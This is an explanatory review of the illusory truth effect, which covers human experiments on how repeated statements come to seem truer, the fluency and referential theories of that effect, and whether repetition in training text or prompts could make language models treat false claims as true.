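# Repetition, fluency and truth judgments in people and language models

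## The question, and what exposure and truth judgment mean for people and models

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Psychologists usually attribute the effect to processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their abilities from enormous collections of text, in which some claims appear once and others many thousands of times. This raises the question of whether repetition also makes a model treat a claim as true.

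Suppose a woman who never bakes reads in a list of household tips that cakes bake at 450 °F. The claim is false for ordinary cakes, which bake at about 350 °F. She reads it on Monday and again on Thursday, when she also rates how true it is on a scale from one to six. The effect of repetition is the difference between her rating and the one she would have given if the claim had been new to her. Nobody can observe the rating she would have given, so experimenters average over many people and many statements.

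Now suppose the same sentence appears four hundred times in the text a company uses to build a language model, in recipes, forum posts and copied web pages, and that even more passages give 350. Months later a user asks for the right oven temperature, and the model returns a number. The two cases look similar, but the woman read a sentence and rated it, whereas the model was numerically adjusted many times and then continued a piece of text. Whether the comparison holds depends on what counts as exposure and what counts as taking a claim to be true in each case.

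### From text to probabilities

A language model is a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. More precisely, the system works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a reply, it picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This is called next-token prediction. Question answering is a case of it, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question.

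A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by running a vast body of text through the network. At each position, the training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in the same context. Each copy of the cake sentence or of a competing sentence causes a few of these shifts.

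Surprisal is the usual measure of how well a model predicted something. It is minus the logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(token) = −log₂ P(token | the text before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose that after the words "Bake the cake at" a model gives "350" a probability of 1/2 and "450" a probability of 1/16. Their surprisals are 1 bit and 4 bits. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss, the quantity minimised during pretraining, as the negative log probability of each actual next token, averaged over the text, which is the same as average surprisal.

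Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use the same number to estimate effort. According to Surprisal Theory, an unexpected word takes longer to read, so low surprisal looks like a machine counterpart of fluency. But a long sentence has a lower probability than a short one simply because its probability is the product of more fractions, so a fair comparison uses two claims that differ in a single word, or averages over tokens. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, also warn against treating the probabilities of different models as interchangeable, since models with different designs compute them differently.

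A more basic limit is also that surprisal measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is true. "Paris has more than nine lampposts" is true, but hardly anyone has had reason to write it. Surprisal also depends on the surrounding words. After "A common beginner's mistake is to set the oven to", a good model should raise the probability of 450, because such sentences often continue that way.

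The prediction objective includes no measure of truth, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this kind of training has no way to enforce it. Later stages train for correctness to some extent. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. One common form, instruction tuning, uses questions and commands paired with suitable responses, and turns a system that only continues text into one that answers. Developers then usually train the model towards responses that people (or other models) prefer, and towards right answers in fields such as mathematics where a program can check them. Training on preferences favours true answers only to the extent that the preferences do. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from a real dataset, in which the preferred answer to a question about ketchup is false but still better than the alternative, which seems to be enough for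 this kind of training to help.

Training a finished model further on new running text, with the original prediction objective, is usually called continual pretraining. Experimenters can use it to add a claim to the model's training text a chosen number of times.

### Two routes by which a claim reaches a model

Pretraining, continual pretraining and fine-tuning all change the weights. We can call exposure to a claim during any of these stages training exposure. Its effect carries over to every later conversation, even though the sentence itself is no longer in the input when a user asks about cakes.

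The other route is the prompt, the text that a model receives while in use. Besides the user's latest question, a prompt can include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, pasted documents and web search results. A claim in the prompt can strongly affect the reply because the network computes each new token from all the text before it. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, though, so the effect ends with the conversation. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, every new conversation begins with the model in the same state. (Products with a "memory" feature generally work around this by putting stored notes back into the prompt.) A falsehood that many websites repeat can therefore reach a chatbot both through its training text and through search results in its prompt.

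A language model can be exposed to a statement in its prompt or during training, and most experiments on people match neither route well. In the usual design, a participant reads some statements, does something else for minutes, days or weeks, and then rates a list that mixes old statements with new ones, with the first list no longer in view. When a statement is repeated inside a prompt, the earlier copy is still there word for word. Training seems closer to the human experiments, because the text is gone afterwards but leaves a lasting change. But one pass over a sentence normally changes the model's weights only a little, and it is part of a process that runs over trillions of tokens. The participant has read the repeated statement only twice, and may also remember the first reading as an event, including where the statement appeared and whether the source looked reliable.

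Comparisons between machine learning and human memory show the same gap. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, liken learning from the prompt to working memory, which lets people grasp a rule from a few examples, and learning in the weights to slow improvement by trial and error. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) also links the prompt to the hippocampus, a brain structure that quickly records single episodes, and compares weight updates to the later consolidation of memories. The woman's Thursday rating doesn't fit neatly into either category. Monday's reading is no longer in her working memory, but it was a single episode rather than years of gradual learning. Its effect formed as quickly as a prompt's but, unlike a prompt's, lasted beyond the occasion. An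 experimenter can imitate parts of this, for instance by training a model briefly on a claim and then asking about it in a new conversation, but has to set this up deliberately because neither prompting nor weight updates provide it automatically.

Researchers also often have less control over repetition when they study models. A psychologist can randomly choose which statements a participant encounters twice, so that repeated and new statements don't differ on average in any other way. On the web, people repeat a claim because it is true, useful or funny, or because they are denying it, and any of these reasons could explain a model's preference for a frequent claim. Researchers can regain this control by inserting claims into a prompt or training set, but studies that count claims in existing text have to rely on statistical adjustment.

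### Four things a model may do with a claim

People in these experiments typically rate how true a statement is. Several measurements of a model could correspond to this rating, but they are not equivalent.

In the simplest case, the model *produces* the claim. For example, someone asks for a cake recipe, and the model's answer gives 450 °F. A single reply is weak evidence because the program draws tokens according to their probabilities. If it sampled directly from the probabilities above, "450" would come out about once in sixteen attempts, even though "350" is eight times as likely. What a model produces also depends on the request, and a short story about an incompetent baker may well contain the wrong temperature.

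A tester with access to the probabilities can skip the sampling and check whether the model gives the claim a *higher probability than a rival*, here by comparing "450" with "350" after the same opening words. This test is precise and repeatable, but it shows only which candidate is more probable. Both may be improbable if a number is an unlikely continuation of the opening words. Many commercial providers do not release the probabilities, so this test is often unavailable for their models.

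The tester can also put the whole statement into the prompt and ask whether it is true, or request a score from one to six. The model then *rates the claim true*, or does not. This method is the most similar to the form the woman filled in. Its results can differ from those obtained by measuring probabilities directly, as Hu and Levy (2023) explain in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In their grammatical example, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities there. The second procedure tests whether the model can report on a sentence as well as continue it, so the results may not agree. The same reasoning applies to facts, because the probability of "450" after "Bake the cake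 at" and the probability of "true" after a question about cakes are different outputs for different inputs.

The most demanding outcome is that the model *relies on the claim and defends it*. The cake example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show what reliance would look like. A model that relies on the claim would set the cake programme to 450 when asked to write the software for a smart oven. When asked to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, it would allow for ovens that run hotter and wear out sooner. Neither request mentions the claim. To test whether the model defends the claim, the paper has a second model argue against it over several turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. A model might rely on the claim without defending it, for example by using the figure in its code but dropping it at the first objection.

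A proverb shows how a model could pass one of these tests and fail another. After "An apple a day keeps the", a competent model will give "doctor" a probability close to one and complete the saying. If a user asks whether eating an apple every day really makes doctors unnecessary, the same model could answer that it does not. It could also draw up a health plan for an elderly patient that keeps every medical appointment. Repetition would then have made the wording very easy to predict without making the model treat the claim as true. A researcher who measured only probabilities would report a strong effect of repetition, while one who measured only truth ratings might report none. The claim about the Paris lampposts is the opposite case, since a model could readily rate it true but would almost never produce it unasked.

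### What a model's "belief" means

Researchers often write that a model "believes" something, but they do not all mean the same thing. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes up a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text in keeping with it, when asked directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether one hidden number, inferred from a model's answers to some prompts, predicts its answers and decisions on others. They set aside whether belief consists in such predictability. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network for a marker of truth that the model uses to work out what to write, and they leave open whether any model has one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that an internal state can represent the world without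 being a belief, because a belief is defective if it is false, and not every representation is held to that standard. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the possibility that such talk is only a stylised shorthand and does not describe actual mental states. The shorthand is enough for studying repetition. A model's "belief" in the cake claim then means measured behaviour, such as preferring 450 to 350, asserting the claim, using it in the oven software or holding to it under challenge, and the word tells readers little unless they also know which behaviour was measured.

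## Experiments on people: how far repetition raises truth ratings

Psychologists have studied how repetition affects truth ratings mostly with obscure trivia, because people rarely know whether such statements are true. The first experiment on the effect was reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). College students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, on a scale from one to seven. The lists mixed true and false statements about politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects, such as "Basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925". Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list were new. The average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 in the first session to 4.6 in the second and 4.7 in the third, while the average for the others barely changed. Ratings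 rose for both true and false repeated statements.

The within-items criterion, as Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) call it in *The truth about the truth*, compares a statement's rating with its own earlier rating. Most later experiments instead use a between-items criterion, the gap between the average ratings of old and new statements in the final list. During the first reading, participants usually do an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement is. To keep the two sets comparable, experimenters usually rotate the statements so that each is old for some participants and new for others.

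### The average effect

Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in a meta-analysis. They expressed the effect of repetition as a standardised difference, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (how widely the ratings spread). The effect was 0.39 by the within-items criterion and about 0.5 by the between-items criterion.

A much larger meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure. It pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated a between-items effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). On a six-point scale where people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.67, as in one experiment described below, an effect of 0.37 is about a quarter of a point.

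Part of the drop from 0.5 comes from a correction for publication bias. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, more than one would expect if researchers also published their failures. Ye and colleagues found that small studies tended to report large effects, a common sign that small studies with weak results go unpublished. Their correction lowers the average to account for this, but they warn that it is less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. They also had to estimate missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes. Even with extreme values for the missing figures, the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so an average effect does seem to exist.

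In 361 of the 366 comparisons, the same people rated both repeated and new statements. In the other five, one group rated only repeated statements and another rated only new ones. The pooled effect for those five was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether repetition raises truth ratings when each person rates only one kind of statement.

### More repetitions

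In a typical study, participants see each statement once before the test, but people may hear a rumour or slogan dozens of times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested more repetitions in two experiments. In the first, 51 participants saw 50 trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days. Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order, for four seconds each time, and participants rated how interesting it was at each showing. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones on a scale from one to six. In the second experiment, 57 participants saw statements one, nine, 18 or 27 times. The average truth ratings were as follows.

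| Showings in the first session | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing raised truth ratings the most. In the second experiment, it added 0.62 points, the next eight showings together added 0.52, and the eighteen after that added 0.09. Hassan and Barber say the largest gain comes when people encounter a statement for the second time, because the test itself counts as an encounter.

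They summarise the pattern as a logarithmic curve:

average rating ≈ a + b × log(number of showings + 1)

The extra 1 is there because zero has no logarithm. On such a curve, every doubling of the quantity in brackets adds the same amount to the rating. The logarithm correlated better with participants' ratings than a straight line did (0.56 against 0.47 on average in the second experiment), but the average ratings level off faster than a logarithm. Going from no showings to one, a single doubling, added 0.62. Going from one to nine, about 2.3 doublings, added about 0.22 per doubling, and going from nine to 27 added about 0.06 per doubling. Hassan and Barber remark that the ratings seem to approach a ceiling after nine showings. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for any particular formula.

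Earlier studies with several repetitions fit this reading, although not all of the researchers interpreted their results this way. Arkes and colleagues (1991) ran six sessions, found a clear rise in truth ratings only from the first to the second, and concluded that further repetition adds nothing. Hassan and Barber reply that increases this small would rarely be statistically significant between neighbouring sessions. In their own first experiment, the only significant difference among the repeated statements was between those shown once and those shown nine times.

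Repetition can also lower belief in a claim if people notice a motive behind it. Koch and Zerback (2013) placed the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. In their statistical model, repetition directly raised belief in the sentence, but it also lowered belief indirectly by making readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. Trivia in random order gives no such reason for suspicion, so the curve in the table may not hold for advertising or political speech.

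### Known facts and absurd claims

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people do not know the answer. One of the study's false statements was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Participants who could name the kilt when asked directly still rated this statement as truer if they had encountered it before.

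Researchers then disagreed about whether knowledge or fluency affects a judgment first. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, describe the two models that Fazio's team compared. In the knowledge-conditional model, people who know the answer use it, and fluency can influence only those who don't. In the fluency-conditional model, fluency can settle the judgment first, and knowledge matters only when it does not. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a person knows a statement is false, and a 0.3 probability that fluency, when it can influence the judgment, makes them answer "true". In the knowledge-conditional model, fluency produces a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of cases. In the fluency-conditional model it does so in 30%. Only the fluency-conditional model fitted the data well. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has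 since reopened the question of whether fluency dominates knowledge. The weaker conclusion that knowing the answer does not make a person immune is enough to explain the kilt result.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found no effect of repetition on claims that nearly everyone finds absurd, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", which suggested that the effect has a limit. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that this apparent limit comes from how the effect was measured. They ran a simulation and a preregistered experiment, whose plan they had fixed in advance. Participants rated how interesting they found statements across the full range of plausibility, then judged repeated and new statements as true or false.

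A numerical example makes their argument easier to follow. In this example, a statement's plausibility in a person's mind varies randomly from one judgment to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "true" whenever it is above zero. Repetition adds 0.3 to the plausibility of every statement. "True" answers rise from 50% to 62% for an ambiguous statement, whose average plausibility starts at zero, and from 2.3% to 4.5% for an absurd one, whose average starts at −2. The increase in percentage points is about five times larger for the ambiguous statement because far more of its judgments start just below zero, where adding 0.3 is enough to change the answer. Repetition also has little visible effect on very plausible statements, because people already answer "true" almost every time.

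The experiment showed this pattern, with an effect in the middle of the range and no detectable effect at the extremes. An equal shift for all claims predicts this, but the effect would also be hard to detect at the bottom of the range if repetition shifted absurd claims less, or not at all. Lacassagne and colleagues therefore tested the bottom of the range with a finer scale. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the earlier study, showed half of them five times, and asked 232 people to rate each one from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). The repeated statements averaged −41.21 and the new ones −43.57.

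So repetition has a tiny effect on absurd claims. After five showings, the gap was 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.12 on a six-point scale, whereas a single showing of ordinary trivia added more than 0.5 in Hassan and Barber's experiments. The participants still thought the statements were false. Since the experiment changed both the number of showings and the scale, it doesn't show which of them made the effect visible.

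Only 53% of these participants rated the repeated statements higher on average, while 28% rated them lower and the rest showed no difference. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may treat familiarity as a sign of falsehood when everything they read is absurd. That is possible, but each average came from only eight statements, and random variation would produce a similar split even if repetition had the same small effect on everyone.

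### Children and adults

Fazio and Sherry (2020), in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, found that repetition raised truth judgments among 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. Prior knowledge again did not protect participants from the effect. The effect is therefore present by the age of five, which it should not be if people had to reason their way to the idea that familiar statements tend to be true. Groups of 24 are too small to show much about how the size of the effect changes with age.

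The effect may be larger in older adults. Hassan and Barber found a larger effect among the older participants in their first experiment, in line with earlier work, so they restricted their second to people aged 18 to 35. Among adults in general, Ye and colleagues report that the effect varies little with cognitive ability and persists when experimenters pay people for accurate answers. However, nearly all the participants came from Europe and North America, so the effect's strength elsewhere is largely unknown.

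### News headlines and warnings

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand applied the method to political news instead of trivia, using actual fake-news headlines from the 2016 US presidential election. Seeing a headline once before made people more likely to judge it accurate. According to Hassan and Barber's summary of the experiments, this happened even when the headline clashed with a participant's politics or when it carried a tag warning that fact-checkers disputed it.

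Across the literature, the effect is smaller for headlines than for trivia. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.17 for headlines and 0.41 for standard statements. They suggest one reason is that researchers choose trivia to be ambiguous but do not select headlines this way. By the rating-scale argument, less ambiguous material should show a smaller effect even if repetition changes people's impressions just as much. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more skeptical. The studies do not distinguish between these explanations.

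Tagging a headline is one of several ways to warn people that a statement may be false, and these methods differ greatly in how well they work. In studies that marked specific statements as false during the exposure phase, the pooled effect fell to −0.18, meaning that people rated repeated statements as slightly *less* true than new ones. Telling participants after the exposure phase which statements were false had the largest influence, though this finding rests on only seven comparisons. Simple labels made no reliable difference, but only five comparisons tested them. The wording of a label may matter, since Ye and colleagues also cite work in which the tag "disputed" did little while the tag "false" removed the effect.

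The evidence on general warnings is more mixed. Jalbert and colleagues (2020) told participants before the exposure phase that many of the statements would be false, and this substantially reduced the effect. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, warnings made no significant difference, whether they came before the first exposure or before the test. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ye and colleagues counted any mention that some of the statements were false as a warning, even though this is much weaker than Jalbert's warning. For nearly half of the comparisons, Ye and colleagues also could not tell whether participants had received any warning before exposure.

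In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) mixed unknown statements with fillers that were either blatantly true or blatantly false, which helps separate the effect of a warning from that of the surrounding statements. Participants rated both repeated and new unknown statements as truer when the fillers were true than when they were false, with or without a warning. Warnings had a narrower effect, reducing the advantage of repeated statements over new ones. Researchers who looked only at ratings of repeated statements could easily mistake one effect for the other.

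### Judging truth at the first encounter

Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it reduces the effect more consistently than a warning does. In the meta-analysis, the pooled effect was 0.47 after passive reading or listening and 0.42 after an unrelated task, but 0.10, with an interval that included zero, when people had first judged the statements' truth.

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used the same materials. Participants saw 60 statements about products from invented brands, some prominently labelled as advertising, some as results of scientific studies, and some unlabelled. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones. In the first experiment, 527 people only read the statements at first,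 and they later rated the repeated ones as truer than the new ones. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it, and their later ratings of repeated and new statements did not differ significantly, although the sample was large enough to detect quite a small effect.

The labels had little influence in either experiment. People who had only read the statements rated those marked as advertising about the same as those marked as scientific results. People who had judged the statements rated the advertising ones slightly lower, perhaps because they occasionally remembered their earlier verdicts. The effect was also the same whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what participants had seen.

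Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, obtained a similar null result in a preregistered experiment. About 300 participants took a true-or-false quiz on claims about history and, after a short distraction, a second quiz that repeated some of the claims. The main test compared repeated with new claims and found no effect of repetition. A secondary test found that ratings of the same claims rose slightly from the first quiz to the second. The null result is not clearly a failed replication, because the first quiz required participants to judge truth, and the effect usually shrinks under that condition. The other null results described here also come from special conditions, such as absurd statements and yes-or-no answers, and they give little reason to doubt the basic effect.

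This appears to conflict with the 1977 experiment, in which students rated truth in every session and their ratings still rose. The two weeks between sessions may explain the difference. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) asked for truth judgments at first exposure and found no repetition effect ten minutes later, but a clear one after a week. Drawing on this and similar work, Ye and colleagues estimate that the protection lasts about two days. Judging a claim carefully once may therefore help only while something of that judgment remains in memory.

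### How long the effect lasts

For years the evidence suggested that the delay before the test made no difference. Dechêne and colleagues found effects of similar size whether the test came on the same day or weeks later. But almost all of their comparisons were between studies that used different statements and tasks, and the few experiments that directly varied the delay had conflicting results.

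In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) measured how the effect of repetition changes over time by testing the same people at four delays. The study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before data collection began. Participants in the United Kingdom sorted trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of old and new statements immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom provided data at all four delays. On a seven-point scale, participants rated repeated statements 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 higher after a week and 0.14 higher after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell.

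The effect thus shrank by four fifths in a month but remained statistically detectable. The newer meta-analysis shows a less regular decline. Its estimates are 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 beyond that, and most of the differences are not significant. These figures again mix studies with different tasks, including some that asked for truth judgments at first exposure, where the effect tends to grow with time. For people who just read a statement once, the direct comparison by Henderson and colleagues is the better guide.

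### Belief formed over years

None of these experiments reproduces how people form beliefs outside the laboratory. Hassan and Barber mention a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only ten per cent of their brains. Repetition probably contributed to this belief, but the survey can't show how much. A teacher may have heard the claim from a trusted colleague or read it in a book, and may have repeated it to pupils.

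Experimenters avoid such complications by choosing at random which statements to repeat, but only on a small scale. In their second experiment, Hassan and Barber fitted all 27 showings into about an hour and did not record how the repetitions were spaced. If a single reading still raises ratings by 0.14 points after a month, regular reminders over many years might add up to a firm conviction, or each might only restore what has faded since the last. None of these experiments varied both the number of repetitions and the delay, so they do not show which happens. The statements were also mostly obscure trivia that nobody had reason to dispute, whereas someone usually disputes a claim that circulates for years.

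A truth rating is also only one sign of belief. Mikell and Powell point out that someone who really believes a claim draws conclusions from it and acts on it. A slightly higher rating might instead reflect a feeling of familiarity that arises only when an experimenter shows the statement again and asks about it. If so, repetition would matter much less in everyday life than the ratings suggest.

Researchers tested whether people absorbed false premises by using pairs of statements. One false premise was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. People who absorbed it should become less willing to accept the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity could not explain such a drop, because participants had not seen the second statement before, and familiarity with its topic should have raised its rating. After the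 true-or-false quiz, seeing a premise shifted ratings of the related statements in the direction the premise implied. The shift was about a third as large as among people told that the premises were facts, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. A second experiment found a larger shift.

This is some evidence that exposure changes more than a feeling of familiarity, and strikingly, it appeared in the same quiz where the main test found no effect on the premises themselves. But participants only rated how true the conclusions were, and in the first experiment they did so minutes after reading the premise. The experiment did not test whether anyone would act on such a conclusion or still believe it a month later.

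## Theory: why ease signals truth to people and why prediction tracks frequency

Repeating a trivia statement adds no evidence for it, yet people rate it as truer. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, set out the fluency account of this effect. Reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader feels this ease but often does not recognise the statement, and so does not trace the ease to the earlier reading. When asked whether the statement is true, the reader takes the ease as a sign that it is.

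The first step has the most direct support. In memory experiments that Reber and Unkelbach review, people were better at identifying partly hidden words if they had recently seen them on a list. They also recognised such words sooner as the words slowly emerged from a covering pattern. Thinking harder about a word helps people consciously remember it later, but it made little difference to these gains.

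The last step is more contested, because people could also judge a statement true by deliberate reasoning. Someone who remembers reading it before may treat the second mention as further evidence. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separate this controlled use of memory from the gain in fluency, which they regard as automatic. The fluency account is meant to explain why truth ratings rise even for statements that people do not recognise.

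### Ease without repetition

If ease makes statements seem true, statements should also seem truer when something other than repetition makes them easy to read. Reber and Schwarz tested this with print colour in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the easily visible statements true more often.

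McGlone and Tofighbakhsh used rhyme instead, in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). They compared sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with versions that ended in a non-rhyming synonym, here "unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The researchers chose 30 sayings that were unfamiliar to the participants, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, so people are unlikely to have trusted the rhyming versions because they were well known. Rhyme is still a less clean test than colour, since "reveals" and "unmasks" differ in more than sound.

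More recent experiments have weakened this evidence. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (2025), Aktepe and Heck report two online studies that varied colour contrast. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, which showed that they were easier to process, but did not judge them true more often. The studies also tested whether ease matters mainly when it is surprising, for example when a clear statement follows several faint ones, and found that this made no difference either. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

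Schmidt found something similar with sentence structure in his doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2025). Repetition raised truth judgments as usual, but the complexity of the syntax made no difference in the first two experiments. The fluency account can explain this if participants noticed that the difficulty came from the syntax and discounted it. But Schmidt points out that a theory is hard to refute if it can add this assumption whenever a manipulation fails. The effect of repetition is much better established than the effect of ease alone, so repetition may work through something other than ease.

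### Familiarity, sources and references

An alternative explanation is that a statement can still feel familiar after people have forgotten where it came from. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) attributed half of their statements to a man and half to a woman, and told participants that one of the two made only true statements and the other only false ones. According to Reber and Unkelbach, participants later judged statements from the false source true more often than new statements. The statements still felt familiar, but participants could not use the source to correct for this.

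This finding differs from the pooled result for statements marked as false during exposure, which people later rated slightly less true than new ones. The results probably differ because a mark helps only people who still remember it. The familiarity account mainly adds an explanation of why a correction can fail even when people saw it. It is compatible with the fluency account, because a feeling of ease may make a statement seem familiar.

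Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, depart further from the fluency account. They propose that people judge whether a statement is true by the items in memory that its words call up (its references) and by how coherently those items are linked. Someone who reads that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days links giraffes, pregnancy and a number. On the second reading the link already exists, so the statement fits what is in memory. The statement may also feel easy to read, but on this account the ease is a by-product of the links and does not cause the judgment.

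In three of their five experiments, both the number of references and their coherence influenced how true people found repeated statements. In another, people judged new statements true more often if those statements shared references with ones they had already seen. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, extend this to conclusions people could draw from what they had read. For example, someone who has read that river A is longer than river B, and that B is longer than river C, may find it truer that A is longer than C.

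These results do not rule out fluency, because people may also find a new statement easier to read if it resembles an old one. Reber and Unkelbach made this point in 2010 and cited evidence that people process coherent groups of words more fluently. Print colour separates the accounts better because it changes how easy a statement is to read without changing any link in memory. If the null results of Aktepe and Heck hold up, they count against fluency as a general cause of truth judgments but not against the referential account.

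### Fluency first or knowledge first

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) compares two multinomial processing trees, a knowledge-conditional model and a fluency-conditional model. Each tree divides a judgment into branching steps and gives each branch a probability. To predict the share of "true" answers, we multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in "true" and add the results.

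Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency leads to the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" if neither settles the matter. In the knowledge-conditional model, fluency matters only if knowledge is missing:

P("true" | true statement) = K + (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

P("true" | false statement) = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

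In the fluency-conditional model, knowledge matters only if fluency has not already settled the answer:

P("true" | true statement) = F + (1 − F) × [K + (1 − K) × G]

P("true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K and G are both 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers.

| | True statements | False statements | Difference |
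|---|---|---|---|
| New statements, both models | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Repeated statements, knowledge-conditional | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Repeated statements, fluency-conditional | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

In the knowledge-conditional model, repetition makes people more likely to answer "true" but no worse at telling true statements from false ones, because the difference between the two columns is always K. In the fluency-conditional model, the difference is (1 − F) × K, so it shrinks as fluency gains influence. Psychologists call the first pattern a response bias and the second a loss of discrimination.

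Fazio's data favoured the fluency-conditional model, but the comparison depends on assumptions that Schmidt and Heck examined in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2024). In three experiments, they varied the proportion of true statements on the final list. A person who expects mostly true statements should guess "true" more often without knowing more facts, so varying the proportion helps separate readiness to say "true" from discrimination, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. The results supported a loss of discrimination, as the fluency-conditional model predicts.

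However, Schmidt and Heck could not reject the knowledge-conditional model if people's knowledge of true statements differs from their knowledge of false ones. For example, suppose that people recognise 70% of true statements as true but only 30% of false ones as false, and that repetition raises the chance of answering "true" without knowledge from 0.5 to 0.6. "True" answers then rise from 85% to 88% for true statements and from 35% to 42% for false ones. The difference falls from 50 points to 46, even though people always use their knowledge when they have it. On balance, the evidence suggests that fluency can override knowledge, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether people are about as good at recognising true statements as false ones.

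### When ease is a good guide

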